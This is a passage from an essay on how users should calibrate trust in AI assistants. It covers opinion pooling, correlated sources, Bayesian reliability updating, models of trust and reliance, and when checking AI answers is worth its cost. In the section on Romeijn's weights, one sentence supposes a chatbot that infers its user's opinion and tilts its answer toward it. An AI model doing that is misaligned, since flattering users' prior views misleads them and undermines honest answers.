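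Letting the weights vary does not solve the problem in general. Gallow gives an example in which each forecast is either one third or two thirds, and the contradiction appears even though the averaging rule applies only where the forecasters, Al and Bert, agree. He thinks the person consulting them must give up the plan to defer fully to each. She could rank them and let Al's opinion override Bert's, or she could defer to neither alone. In his illustration of the second option, she hears a forecast of one third from Al and settles on a probability of five twelfths, because she allows for what Bert might know. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility result to a larger class of pooling rules and examine imperfect trust as one way to avoid it. The contradiction therefore gives a user no reason to avoid partial trust, which may help to resolve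 it.

Averaging can still be coherent if some weights are negative. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, define an expert as someone who started with the same information and opinions as the user and has since learned more. In one of their examples, with numbers added for illustration, a user has no idea how often a machine part passes inspection and treats every pass rate as equally likely. Two experts test separate batches of eight parts, and seven parts pass in each batch. Each expert gives the next part a 0.8 chance of passing, but the combined record of 14 passes in 16 supports 0.83. A weighted average equals 0.83 if each expert has a weight of 10/18 and the user's starting opinion of 0.5 has a weight of −2/18. This last weight is negative because both experts' figures already include the starting opinion. Dawid and colleagues prove that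 the three weights can never all be positive, and that if the starting opinion gets no weight, at least one expert must be redundant.

In 2018 Richard Bradley published a result that seemed to contradict theirs by ruling out linear averaging unless the experts always give the same report. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. Gallow's proof and the 1995 results are enough to make the case against fixed weights without it.

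### When averaging is correct

Averaging two reports is right when only one of them applies and the user does not know which. Suppose a client asks the analyst whether a firm has filed its accounts, and two firms share the name. The assistant gives a probability of 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other. If the client is equally likely to mean either firm, the probability that the intended firm has filed is 0.55. The two reports are about different firms, so neither adds evidence to the other.

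With a single source, a weight can have a clear meaning. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, considers a source that is nearly certain one way or the other. The correct weight for such a source is the probability that it says yes to a true claim minus the probability that it says yes to a false one. For the source above, this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A user who starts at a probability of 0.5 and hears a firm yes moves to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires.

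But a user with a prior of 0.1 would move to 0.82 with the same weight, where Bayes' rule gave 0.5. For 0.82 to be correct, the source would have to say yes to 82% of true claims and only 2% of false ones, so its error rates would have to change with the user's prior. Romeijn notes that someone who pools in this way must always expect the source to reinforce her existing leaning. That expectation might be right for a chatbot that infers its user's opinion from the question and tilts its answer towards it, but it makes little sense for a source that has no information about her opinion.

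*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* gives a more general defence by deriving something close to equal-weight averaging from a principle of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic together with probabilities about probabilities. This shows that a person can have coherent reasons to average, but it doesn't make half weight a sensible default for an AI assistant, whose answers deserve much more weight on some questions and much less on others.

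### Sources that share their errors

The 99% figure for two agreeing sources holds only if they make mistakes independently. If the second source simply repeats the first, its agreement adds nothing and the user should stay at 0.9. Suppose the second source copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently. Both will then assert a true claim with probability 0.9 × 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.55. The multiplier falls from 81 to about 16, and a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.94. Even if the second source copies only a tenth of the time, the multiplier falls to 43.

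Both 0.94 and 0.99 favour the claim, but the difference determines whether the analyst should check it, because her break-even error rate is 5%. Two independent sources that agree leave a 1.2% chance of error, so she can move on. If one of them copies half the time, the chance is 6% and she should look the answer up. Tammet and colleagues make a related point about tests of pooling rules. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the rules they compare return values from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of them lead to the same decision if the user acts on whatever is more likely than not. A test that counts only right and wrong decisions at that threshold cannot distinguish those four rules.

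Dawid and colleagues give a formula for one standard case, in which two equally informative sources see evidence with normally distributed noise and a correlation of *ρ*. Starting from even odds, the user adds the logarithms of the reported odds and divides by 1 + *ρ*. With no correlation, this means multiplying the odds. As the correlation approaches one, the result approaches the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 when both sources report 0.9. Tammet and colleagues find that this averaging, known as geometric pooling, is correct when both reports repeat the same evidence.

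A user therefore needs to know how accurate each of two sources is and how often both are wrong on the same questions. She cannot work out the second from their separate accuracy scores.

### When the source's reliability is itself uncertain

So far we have assumed that the user knows the source's error rates. Usually she has to estimate them, and if she cannot check the source's answers, she must rely mainly on how well those answers fit what she already believes.

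Philosophers have two prominent models of a partly reliable source. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, published in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose answers have no connection with the truth, and the user gives some probability to each. In Erik Olsson's, reliability can take any value from always right to always wrong, and the user spreads her probability over the whole range. In both models, one report changes both her belief in the claim and her trust in the source. In the basic version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can be is uninformative, and the user then ignores it. In Olsson's, she may come to think that the source is wrong more often than right, and then take its assertion of a claim as evidence against the claim.

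In a simple mixture of the two models, a user is 90% sure of a claim and thinks a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing. An accurate source would agree with her with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a guessing source would agree with probability 0.5. Each kind of source has a probability of 0.5, so halving these probabilities and the matching probabilities of disagreement gives the probabilities of the four possible cases.

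| | Source is 90% accurate | Source is guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source agrees with her | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Source disagrees with her | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

If the source disagrees, the probability that it is accurate falls from 0.5 to 0.09/0.34, or about 0.26, and her confidence in the claim falls from 0.90 to 0.79. If it agrees, the probability that it is accurate rises to 0.41/0.66, or about 0.62, and her confidence in the claim rises to 0.95. Her only new evidence about the claim comes from the source, so her trust in the source has changed according to whether it agrees with her, not whether it is right.

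The stance is still coherent. Before she reads the answer, her expected trust afterwards is 0.66 × 0.62 + 0.34 × 0.26, which is 0.5, the same as her trust now. This holds for any Bayesian update. If she expects to trust the assistant more after another month of ordinary use, she should already trust it more.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how the source affects belief in a message and how the message affects opinions of the source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their view of sources that are independent or share a background, and their results support Bovens and Hartmann's model. Participants at first thought less of a source that asserted something unlikely. The tasks were simple and the scenarios brief, so the results are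 better evidence of the direction in which people revise their trust than of how trust develops over months of use.

### Where updating on agreement leads

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents who reasoned perfectly except that they could misjudge the quality of their evidence. They compared several ways of estimating that quality, including learning from outcomes and from whether reports matched the agent's expectations. In some conditions, agents who misjudged their evidence still reached accurate beliefs, while in others none of these methods helped.

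Extending the worked example shows that a user who judges a source against her own beliefs can reach the right or wrong conclusion about it. Suppose she puts 50 separate claims to a source that is in fact 90% accurate, and she is 90% sure of each claim. If she is right about 90% of them, the source will agree with her on about 41, and she will put the odds that it is accurate at about 65,000 to 1. If she is overconfident and right about only 60%, it will agree on about 29, and she will put the odds that it is guessing at about 1,200 to 1, though her arithmetic is correct in both cases. If she is right less than about 72% of the time, more answers from the accurate source will make her surer that it is guessing. She would also trust a source that agreed with all her opinions more than the accurate one.

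The result also depends on whether she keeps track of how her belief in a claim and her trust in the source are connected. Suppose the source denies one claim four times, with a fresh chance of error each time. If she tracks the connection, she ends up giving the claim a probability of 0.44 and the source a 0.51 chance of being accurate. Her trust recovers after an initial fall because a guesser is unlikely to deny the claim four times in a row. If she instead stores the two probabilities separately after each denial, her trust sinks to 0.09 and she still gives the claim a probability of 0.62. Applications of Bovens and Hartmann's model generally consider all the reports together. Olsson's model, which researchers have mostly used to simulate large groups, treats repeated reports as independent to save computation. Considering the reports together can still mislead her, because an AI system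 asked the same question four times may well make the same error each time. In that case she should count the four denials as little more than one.

Two careful users can also end up further apart after reading the same things. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) uses a Bayesian model to show that different initial views of the sources are enough to cause this. Suppose one source asserts a claim, another denies it, and both users initially give the claim a probability of 0.5. The first user thinks the asserting source is 90% accurate and the denying source 60%, and moves to 0.86. The second user swaps those two estimates and moves to 0.14.

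Defenders of joint updating can reply that a user who cannot check a source's answers has no good alternative. If implausible answers never counted against the source, she would have no defence against absurd advice. The method also works well for people whose confidence matches their record, as the first version of the 50 claims shows. These replies are persuasive as a defence of the method's rationality, but they don't show that it corrects itself, because an overconfident user gets no signal that the error is hers. Simulations that compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with Olsson's also leave open how trust in a source could begin from testimony alone.

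Checking the source's answers provides the missing signal. Whatever the user believed beforehand, a right answer raises the odds that the source is accurate by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and a wrong answer lowers them by a factor of five. If the source is accurate and the user is well calibrated, a checked answer also provides about two thirds more evidence on average than a comparison with her own opinion. Yang and colleagues list the tendency for failures to weigh more than successes as a property of trust in automation. This tendency need not be a bias, since one failure cancels nearly three successes in this example.

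### Deferring to a better-informed source

Formal work on deference is about when a person should adopt a source's probabilities as her own. The basic principle is that when she learns that the source gives a claim probability *x*, her own probability should become *x*. The woman in Gallow's proof wanted to defer to both Al and Bert in this way. Such deference suits a source that knows everything she knows and more, whose word can safely replace her own reasons.

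The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes deferring to a database expert, who has more information, from deferring to an analyst expert, who is better at judging what information shows. If a user knows something that a database expert does not, she should adopt what the expert would believe given that extra fact. With an AI assistant, she can often find this out by including the fact in her question. If she trusts a source's reading of the evidence but not its starting assumptions, she should keep her own prior and multiply its odds by the same factor the source applied to its own. For instance, a source that moved from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 multiplied its odds by four, and the same factor takes a user from 0.2 to 0.5.

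The basic principle fails for sources that are unsure whether their own opinions are the right ones to have. In *Deference Done Better*, Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) propose that a person defers to a source if she would rather rely on its opinions than on her own, whatever the decision. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than hers. It is also equivalent to requiring that, if she learns that the source's estimate of some quantity is at least a given value, her own estimate be at least that value too.

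Few users could say this of an AI assistant for every decision they face. But the test can also be applied to a restricted set of questions, and it then describes scope-limited trust. The analyst might pass it for company registers but fail it for court rulings if she knows court rulings well. However, the test compares the source's opinions only with her own and ignores the option of looking the answer up.

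## Models of how trust and use change each other

The probability models take a run of answers as given and describe what a user should conclude from it. In practice, the answers she sees depend partly on what she does. In some models that include this dependence, trust reaches the same level wherever it starts, while in others it ends up high or low depending on early luck.

### The feedback loop

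Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which an operator who distrusts an automatic controller leaves it off and so misses its successes. Conversely, an operator who trusts the controller watches it less closely and misses some of its faults, so her trust may keep growing even if faults occur now and then.

The strength of the loop between trust and use depends on how much people can see of a system they are not relying on. Lee and See contrast a system that points out possible targets with one that controls a pump. People can ignore the first system's cues and still see whether the cues were right, but an operator who runs the pump by hand cannot see how well the controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest that this may be why, in one experiment, trust in a pump controller did not fully recover after its reliability improved. People can break the loop by temporarily accepting worse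 performance to find out how a system behaves.

### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned the loop into equations. Their operator supervises a process that can run under automatic or manual control. She has a belief, *B*, about the controller's true capability, *C*. When she can observe the controller, her belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step:

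*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (*C* − *B*(*n* − 1)) / *b*₁.

The number *b*₁ describes how well the interface conveys the controller's capability. At 1 it conveys it perfectly, and at 100 the operator can barely sense a gradual change. When she cannot observe the controller, her belief drifts back towards her initial belief, *B*(0), at a speed set by a second number:

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (*B*(0) − *B*(*n* − 1)) / *b*₀.

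Trust follows belief with a delay:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) *T*(*n* − 1) + *s B*(*n*) + noise.

If *s* is 0.5, her new trust is the average of her old trust and her current belief, plus the noise. Her self-confidence, meaning her confidence in her own manual control, follows equations of the same form. Her preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to automatic control if this preference rises above a threshold, *θ*, and to manual control if it falls below −*θ*. In between, she keeps using the same mode.

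Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1 and a controller normally has a capability of 0.9. The operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7. She would have rated the controller at 0.65 before she had any experience with it, but her belief and her trust have since both reached 0.9. Let *b*₁ be 2, *b*₀ be 10, *s* be 0.5 and *θ* be 0.1, and ignore the noise. A fault then cuts the controller's capability to 0.2 for two trials. After the first trial her belief is 0.55 and her trust is 0.725, slightly above her self-confidence, so she leaves the controller on. After the second her trust is 0.55 and her preference is −0.15, so she switches to manual control. A technician then repairs the fault. The table shows her preference after each trial, both for when she can observe the controller's capability while it is off and for when she cannot.

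| Trial | Controller | Preference if she can observe it | Preference if she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Faulty | −0.15 (switches to manual) | −0.15 (switches to manual) |
| 3 | Repaired | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| 4 | Repaired | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| 5 | Repaired | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| 6 | Repaired | 0.11 (switches back) | −0.24 |
| Long run | Repaired | 0.20 | −0.05 |

If she can observe the controller, she is using it again four trials after the repair. Otherwise she never goes back to it, although it performs better than she does. If the fault had lasted only one trial, she would have kept the controller on and her trust would have recovered in both cases. Her reliance is therefore stable against a one-trial fault but not against a two-trial fault.

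### When there are two resting points

While the controller is on, her preference moves towards its capability minus her self-confidence, which is 0.2, so she leaves it on. While it is off, she cannot observe it, and her preference moves towards her initial belief minus her self-confidence, which is −0.05. She would need a preference above 0.1 to switch it on, so she leaves it off. There are two resting points whenever the first difference is above −*θ* and the second is below *θ*. If she could always observe the controller, her preference would move towards 0.2 in both modes, and she would end up using it wherever she started.

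With an initial belief of 0.85, she would go back to the controller about 23 trials after the repair, even without observing it, because her original opinion would have returned. If her belief instead stayed where it was when she gave up, she would never go back, however high her opinion had been at first. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, Meyer and Zwiebel (2007) assume a similar return to a baseline for decisions in general. In their model, each accepted opportunity makes later information more precise, while each rejection resets the stock of information.

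People can also get stuck with a system that is worse than they are. Suppose an operator can judge her manual skill only by using it, as Gao and Lee assume for their experiment. Her true skill is 0.9, but she initially rates it at 0.5, and the controller's capability is 0.6. While the controller is on, her preference for it settles at 0.1. She would take over only if that preference fell below −0.1, so she keeps using the controller.

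Two resting points can exist even if she observes everything. If the controller is better than she is by only 0.05, the difference is smaller than the threshold, so she keeps using whichever mode she is already in, and she loses little performance by doing so. Noise makes all these resting points less permanent, because chance variation can carry her preference across a threshold, though this may take a long time.

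Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice plant. In the four conditions, it accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in operators' reliance. But they chose the parameters partly by searching for values that fitted the data, so these figures show that the model can reproduce the behaviour, not how well it would predict new behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) concludes that their model needs fitting to a greater range of data.

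The fit is especially weak evidence for two resting points. Every trial began under automatic control, so the operators could always see how the controller was working. Gao and Lee's preferred value of *b*₀, which governs the drift back to the initial belief, improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. They compared a controller that operators could always observe with one they could observe only while using it, but only in a separate simulation. After a fault, the simulated operators returned more readily to the controller they could always observe. Gao and Lee suggest this difference may explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and not in others.

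The data support the threshold. Operators tended to spend all or none of a trial under automatic control, and in one condition removing the threshold from the model reduced its fit from 79% to 6%. In the simulations, operators whose trust equalled their self-confidence had about a 61% chance of using automatic control. This average can look like partial reliance, but at any moment each simulated operator relies on the controller completely or not at all.

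### Models in which trust settles at a middle level

Guo and Yang reach a different result because in their model trust has no effect on what people see. The model keeps one running total for successes and another for failures. Together, the totals define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1, and its mean is the predicted trust. The totals start at values that reflect the person's initial attitude, but these values matter less as outcomes accumulate. With their illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time approaches 16/26, or about 0.62, from any starting point.

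This single resting point depends on the assumptions that the person sees every outcome and that the system's reliability never changes. Both held closely enough in the experiment Guo and Yang used, in which 39 people completed 100 trials with simulated drones in about an hour. Their model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It used each person's reported trust from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. These results are good evidence about people who receive complete feedback, but not about people whose trust determines how much feedback they get.

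The two models also treat old evidence differently. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who can see the controller responds as quickly to a fault on the thousandth trial as on the first. In Guo and Yang's, each new outcome counts for less as the totals grow, so trust is stable partly because it responds slowly to real changes. Suppose the analyst has learned the outcome of 1,000 answers, 96% of them right, and gives successes and failures equal weight. An update to the assistant then lowers its accuracy to 86%. At 200 answers a week, her trust is still 0.94 after one week and takes seven and a half weeks to fall to 0.90.

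*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) combines thresholds like Gao and Lee's with trust that changes independently of use. In the model, drivers use automation if their trust is high enough, their perceived risk is low enough or their mental workload is high enough. Trust responds to how complex the road situation is, whether or not the automation is on. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator and allowed only parameter values with which trust settles, so their results cannot be evidence that trust is stable.

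Gao and Lee, like Guo and Yang, assume that each observed outcome moves belief or trust a little. But in data from Biswas and colleagues, most reported beliefs did not move at all after feedback, which suggests a less gradual process. Reported beliefs were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. For someone who gives a system a 96% chance of being right, a failure is much more surprising than a success. A trusted system's failures would therefore still tend to change that person's belief, provided the person sees them.

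### Learning only from what one uses

The trap for a distrusted system is an example of a general problem with learning from experience. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that repeating whatever has worked biases people against options that at first seem worse than they are, which is known as the hot stove effect. If an option does better than usual at first, people keep choosing it and discover that they overrated it, but if it does worse than usual, they avoid it and never learn that they underrated it. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but people then stay longer with options that really are poor.

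The effect can appear in Guo and Yang's model if the user can stop using the assistant. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on some kind of task, and a user will stop using it for that task if her trust ever falls below one half. She starts with a favourable total of 2 and an unfavourable total of 1. If successes and failures each add 1, she has a 6% chance of ever stopping. If failures add 2, the chance is 37.5%, mostly because a failure on the very first task makes her stop. If she kept seeing outcomes after she stopped, her trust would rise to about 0.67 in the long run, a little below the assistant's success rate. But because she learns only from use, counting failures double often makes her stop for good.

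*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a bad impression has a similar effect even if it only makes people try an option less often. In the paper's example, a learner samples two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. She takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below it. About 59% of such learners end up with a negative average, because the later samples dilute good first impressions more than bad ones.

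Denrell also proves the reverse. People who take fewer samples when early results are good will, on average, overestimate what they are sampling. This applies to anyone who checks less after a run of correct answers. Suppose the analyst checks 20 answers from the assistant, whose error rate is 4%. If she finds no errors, which happens 44% of the time, she checks ten more and stops. If she finds any, she checks another 180. The error rate in her checks would average 3% across many repetitions, even though she counted every error correctly. She could avoid the bias by deciding in advance how many answers to check.

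The bias is weaker for someone who takes account of how few answers she has checked. Denrell proves that a Bayesian learner's beliefs are right on average under any such policy. But most Bayesian learners who sample less when their impression is good still end up too optimistic, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. The minority who end up too pessimistic are wrong by more, so the average belief is still right.

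### What an AI assistant lets its user see

As with the target-cueing system, people can see an AI assistant's output without acting on it, but reading an answer often doesn't reveal whether it is right. Gao and Lee's model assumes that an operator learns a controller's capability by using it, which is reasonable for a pump because a fault soon affects the process. But a user who pastes a wrong date from an assistant into a report may never hear about the error. To learn how capable an assistant is, users therefore often have to check its answers or find out the outcome some other way.

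This makes the trap for a distrusted system fairly weak. If the analyst researches court rulings herself, she can still ask the assistant each question afterwards and check its answer against what she found, which takes seconds. She could miss an improvement only by not asking, though someone who has given up on a tool may well not bother.

The trap for a trusted system is stronger. Suppose the assistant's error rate on some kind of question is 8%, which is above the analyst's break-even rate of 5%, so she ought to check. Suppose also that her colleagues repair the errors she misses but tell her about only a quarter of them. If she checks every answer, she sees the 8% error rate and has good reason to continue. If she checks none, she hears about errors in only 2% of the answers, so she seems to have good reason not to start. On these assumptions, both habits are stable for any true error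 rate between 5% and 20%. Below 5% she would stop checking anyway, and above 20% she would hear about enough errors to start.

She could correct the 2% by multiplying it by four if she knew that three quarters of the errors never reached her, but she can't learn that fraction from the complaints alone. Checking a fixed share of answers at random would remove the second resting point, because it would give her an unbiased estimate of the 8% error rate whatever she believed beforehand.

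There is some evidence that this loop operates with language models. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers. People given explanations from a language model trusted the AI behind the answers more and missed more of its errors. The researchers suggest that the effect may be cyclical, with higher trust leading to less critical evaluation. This cycle is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring the same people repeatedly. Pyae points out that chatbot users can quickly look up a fact elsewhere, which was often impossible with older decision aids. The loop may therefore be easier to break with chatbots, for users who want to.

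People can check an AI assistant less without ending up with false beliefs. In the model in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), people check an assistant's verdicts less as they come to see it as more reliable, but after every verdict they receive a correct explanation from another source. They estimate the assistant's reliability as a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen. Someone who was told that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and who gives this the weight of 20 verdicts, would put its reliability at 98% after seeing 80 correct ones. If the assistant started making mistakes, people would learn of them from the explanations. The drawback in this model is lost practice, because people retain the ability to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves. So far Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations.

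*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) presents the model closest to ordinary AI use. Its simulated users solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking it, or verify the answer. They learn whether an answer is correct only by verifying it, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and overly favourable signal. They may also find accepting unchecked answers more attractive when they see others doing it.

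In a simplified version, people either accept answers unchecked or take care. Taking care has an advantage *c*, and the appeal of accepting grows by *p* times the share of people who already accept, *u*. If *k* measures how decisively people choose the better option, this share settles where

*u* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*pu* − *c*))).

Two stable values are possible only if *kp* is greater than 4 and *c* lies within a certain range. For example, with *k* = 10, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the share of people who accept answers without checking them settles near 7% or near 93%, depending on where it starts. With *c* = 0.2, the only stable value is a high one.

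The two stable states disappeared in the full simulation. As the pull of other people's behaviour rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices to verify fell gradually from 29% to 0.2%. At every strength, groups that began with low trust ended up in the same place as groups that began with high trust. Biswas attributes this to chance, differences among people and changes over time in the benefit of taking care. She expects overreliance in practice to develop gradually, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden collapse in checking. Her simulation also shows that learning the full truth only by verifying is not enough to produce two stable states. The simulated users still got some information from unverified answers, and because their choices were partly random, some went on verifying even when accepting looked better.

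## Models of when checking is worth its cost

If a user knows how often an AI system is wrong, and their tasks are all alike, simple arithmetic shows that the best policy is almost always to check everything or nothing. This result depends on assumptions that rarely all hold in practice, and relaxing almost any of them can make sampled checking, a form of partial trust, the best policy.

### The break-even error rate

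Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the cost of a check and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. An unchecked answer costs *eL* on average and a checked one costs *c*, so the analyst should check if

*eL* > *c*, or equivalently *e* > *c*/*L*.

Each check takes her three minutes and a missed error loses her 60, so she breaks even at an error rate of 3/60, or 5%. The assistant's actual error rate is 4%, so an unchecked answer loses her 2.4 minutes on average, and she should check nothing. If the rate were 10%, she would lose an average of six minutes per unchecked answer and should check everything.

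If she checks a random fraction *f* of the answers, her average cost per answer is

*fc* + (1 − *f*)*eL* = *eL* + *f*(*c* − *eL*).

This is a straight line in *f*, so it is lowest when she checks either nothing or everything. At a 4% error rate, each check loses her 0.6 minutes on average, and at 10% each check saves her three. The fraction she checks makes no difference only when the error rate is exactly 5%.

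W. Edwards Deming derived the same all-or-none rule for factories that inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker spent $0.30 testing every integrated circuit it bought, although 0.015% were faulty and a faulty one cost $30 to fix later. Its break-even rate was 1%, so it was wasting nearly $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, only one transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, but checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The store's break-even rate was 0.05%, so it should have checked every transaction, even though its staff made errors far less often than the analyst's assistant does.

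Under the rule's assumptions, a sample doesn't even help in deciding whether to check the rest. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) explains Alexander Mood's 1943 result that if a process produces faults independently at a fixed, known rate, the number of faults in a sample is unrelated to the number in the remainder. An analyst who knows that the error rate is 4% and finds three errors in a sample of 20 answers should still expect 7.2 errors in the other 180.

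But applying Deming's rule requires knowing that the rate is fixed. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, calls it a critical assumption of the rule that the factory monitors its process continuously and keeps out batches made while the process was unstable. SPC for Excel likewise warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The rule therefore still requires sampling to establish that its assumptions hold.

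### Answers that differ in risk or stakes

The assistant's 4% error rate is an average of about 1.3% on company registers and 12% on court rulings. If the analyst checks all 50 answers about rulings and none of the 150 about registers, she spends 150 minutes on checks and 120 on repairs. The total is 270 minutes, compared with 480 if she checks nothing and 600 if she checks everything. She checks a quarter of the answers but still follows the all-or-none rule within each group.

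Differences in stakes have the same effect. If an error in a client's contract would take ten hours to repair, the break-even rate for answers that go into contracts is 0.5%, and she should check even the answers about registers.

The analyst could sort answers more finely by the assistant's stated confidence if she knew how often it was right at each level. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) models a reviewer who uses an AI system's reports to decide which cases a person should examine. Its basic version assumes that the reviewer already knows how often the system gives each report when the right answer is yes and when it is no. The paper notes that in practice someone has to estimate these frequencies from cases that a person has also verified. If the analyst checked only the answers that the assistant marked as doubtful, she would have no evidence of how often the confident ones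 were right.

Limited time is another reason to check selectively. At a 10% error rate the analyst would want to check all 200 answers, but with two hours a week to spare she could check only 40, and should choose those where a check saves the most per minute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure will grow because automating work is getting cheaper faster than verifying it, which encourages firms to use unverified output. Making answers cheaper to produce doesn't change the break-even rate, but it gives the same reviewers more answers to check, which makes each reviewer's time more valuable.

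A user can also do the task by hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, judges whether a tool is worth using mainly by how much it costs to check an output compared with producing it. A tool that copies fields out of documents meets this standard even if someone reviews every output, because comparing a field with the original is quick. Tools for work that is mostly judgement do not, because reviewing a decision properly takes nearly as long as making it. The paper advises firms to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether its citations are traceable, as well as how accurate it is. With such a system, an analyst could check fewer answers and finish each check sooner.

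### Checks that also provide information

So far the analyst has known the assistant's error rates. Suppose she starts using it for a new kind of question and thinks there is a 75% chance that its error rate is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 10%. The expected error rate is 4%, so if the only benefit of checking she counts is catching errors, she should check nothing.

However, she could check the first 50 answers to learn more about the error rate. She would lose 30 minutes compared with leaving them unchecked. If she finds three or more errors, her expected error rate under Bayes' rule is above 5%, and she should check everything from then on. Otherwise, she should stop checking. Compared with never checking, this plan saves her an average of 0.56 minutes on each later answer, so she recovers the 30 minutes after another 54 answers. Over the next 1,000 answers, she can expect to save nearly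 nine hours after subtracting the 30 minutes. Mood's result doesn't rule out this plan, because it applies only when she already knows the error rate.

A check has this additional value only if its result could change what she does. If the two possible error rates were 2% and 4%, both would be below break-even, and no sample would give her a reason to check more. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether language models can make such choices about imperfect partners. Testing a partner before relying on it was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping the test was best in 32. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have lowered later costs even if it had been free. The models sometimes paid for tests that were not worth their price and sometimes skipped tests that were.

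If the error rate never changed, the analyst would eventually know it well enough to stop sampling. A rate that can change gives her a reason to continue indefinitely. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) models a firm that evaluates its AI agents in batches while their reliability drifts. If the firm's estimate has variance *P* after one batch, the variance grows to *P* + *qs* over the next *s* weeks, where *q* measures how fast reliability drifts. A new batch of *n* checks then reduces it to

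1 / (1/(*P* + *qs*) + *n*/*σ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of a single check.

The analyst can use this to set a rough schedule. Suppose her estimate of the error rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a variance of 4, and the variance grows by 1 each week. After five weeks it is 9. At an error rate near 4%, a single check has a variance of about 384, so a batch of 50 reduces the variance of her estimate to 4.1, close to the original 4. Another 50 checks immediately afterwards would reduce it only to 2.7. Checking a batch of 50 every five weeks, or 5% of her answers, would therefore keep her uncertainty roughly constant.

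The weak point of this argument is the estimate of *q*, because a developer can update an assistant overnight and users may have little basis for guessing how often updates will come or how much they will change. If the analyst sets *q* too low, she will sample too rarely to notice a change soon, and if she sets it too high, she will waste time on unneeded checks.

People sometimes sample too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a fluctuating signal, with a cost for each sample and a penalty for inaccurate predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were optimal. The task had explicit costs and a constantly changing signal, so it is a poor guide to how often people check an assistant after months of good results.

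### Checks that miss errors

Real checks do not find every error. If a three-minute check found only 60% of them, it would save 36 minutes per error on average. The analyst's break-even error rate would rise from 5% to 8.3%, but the choice would still be between checking everything and checking nothing.

That changes if she can choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the result. It assumes that verification has diminishing returns, since obvious errors take little effort to find and subtle ones take much more. In one version, a check of *t* minutes finds a share 1 − *e*^(−*at*) of errors, where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *a* measures the worker's skill at finding errors.

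With *a* = 1, a three-minute check finds 95% of errors, which is close to the original assumption. But the analyst loses less time if she checks every answer for about 53 seconds than if she checks only some of them fully. She then finds 58% of the errors, and checks and repairs together take her 375 minutes a week, compared with the 480 she would lose by checking nothing.

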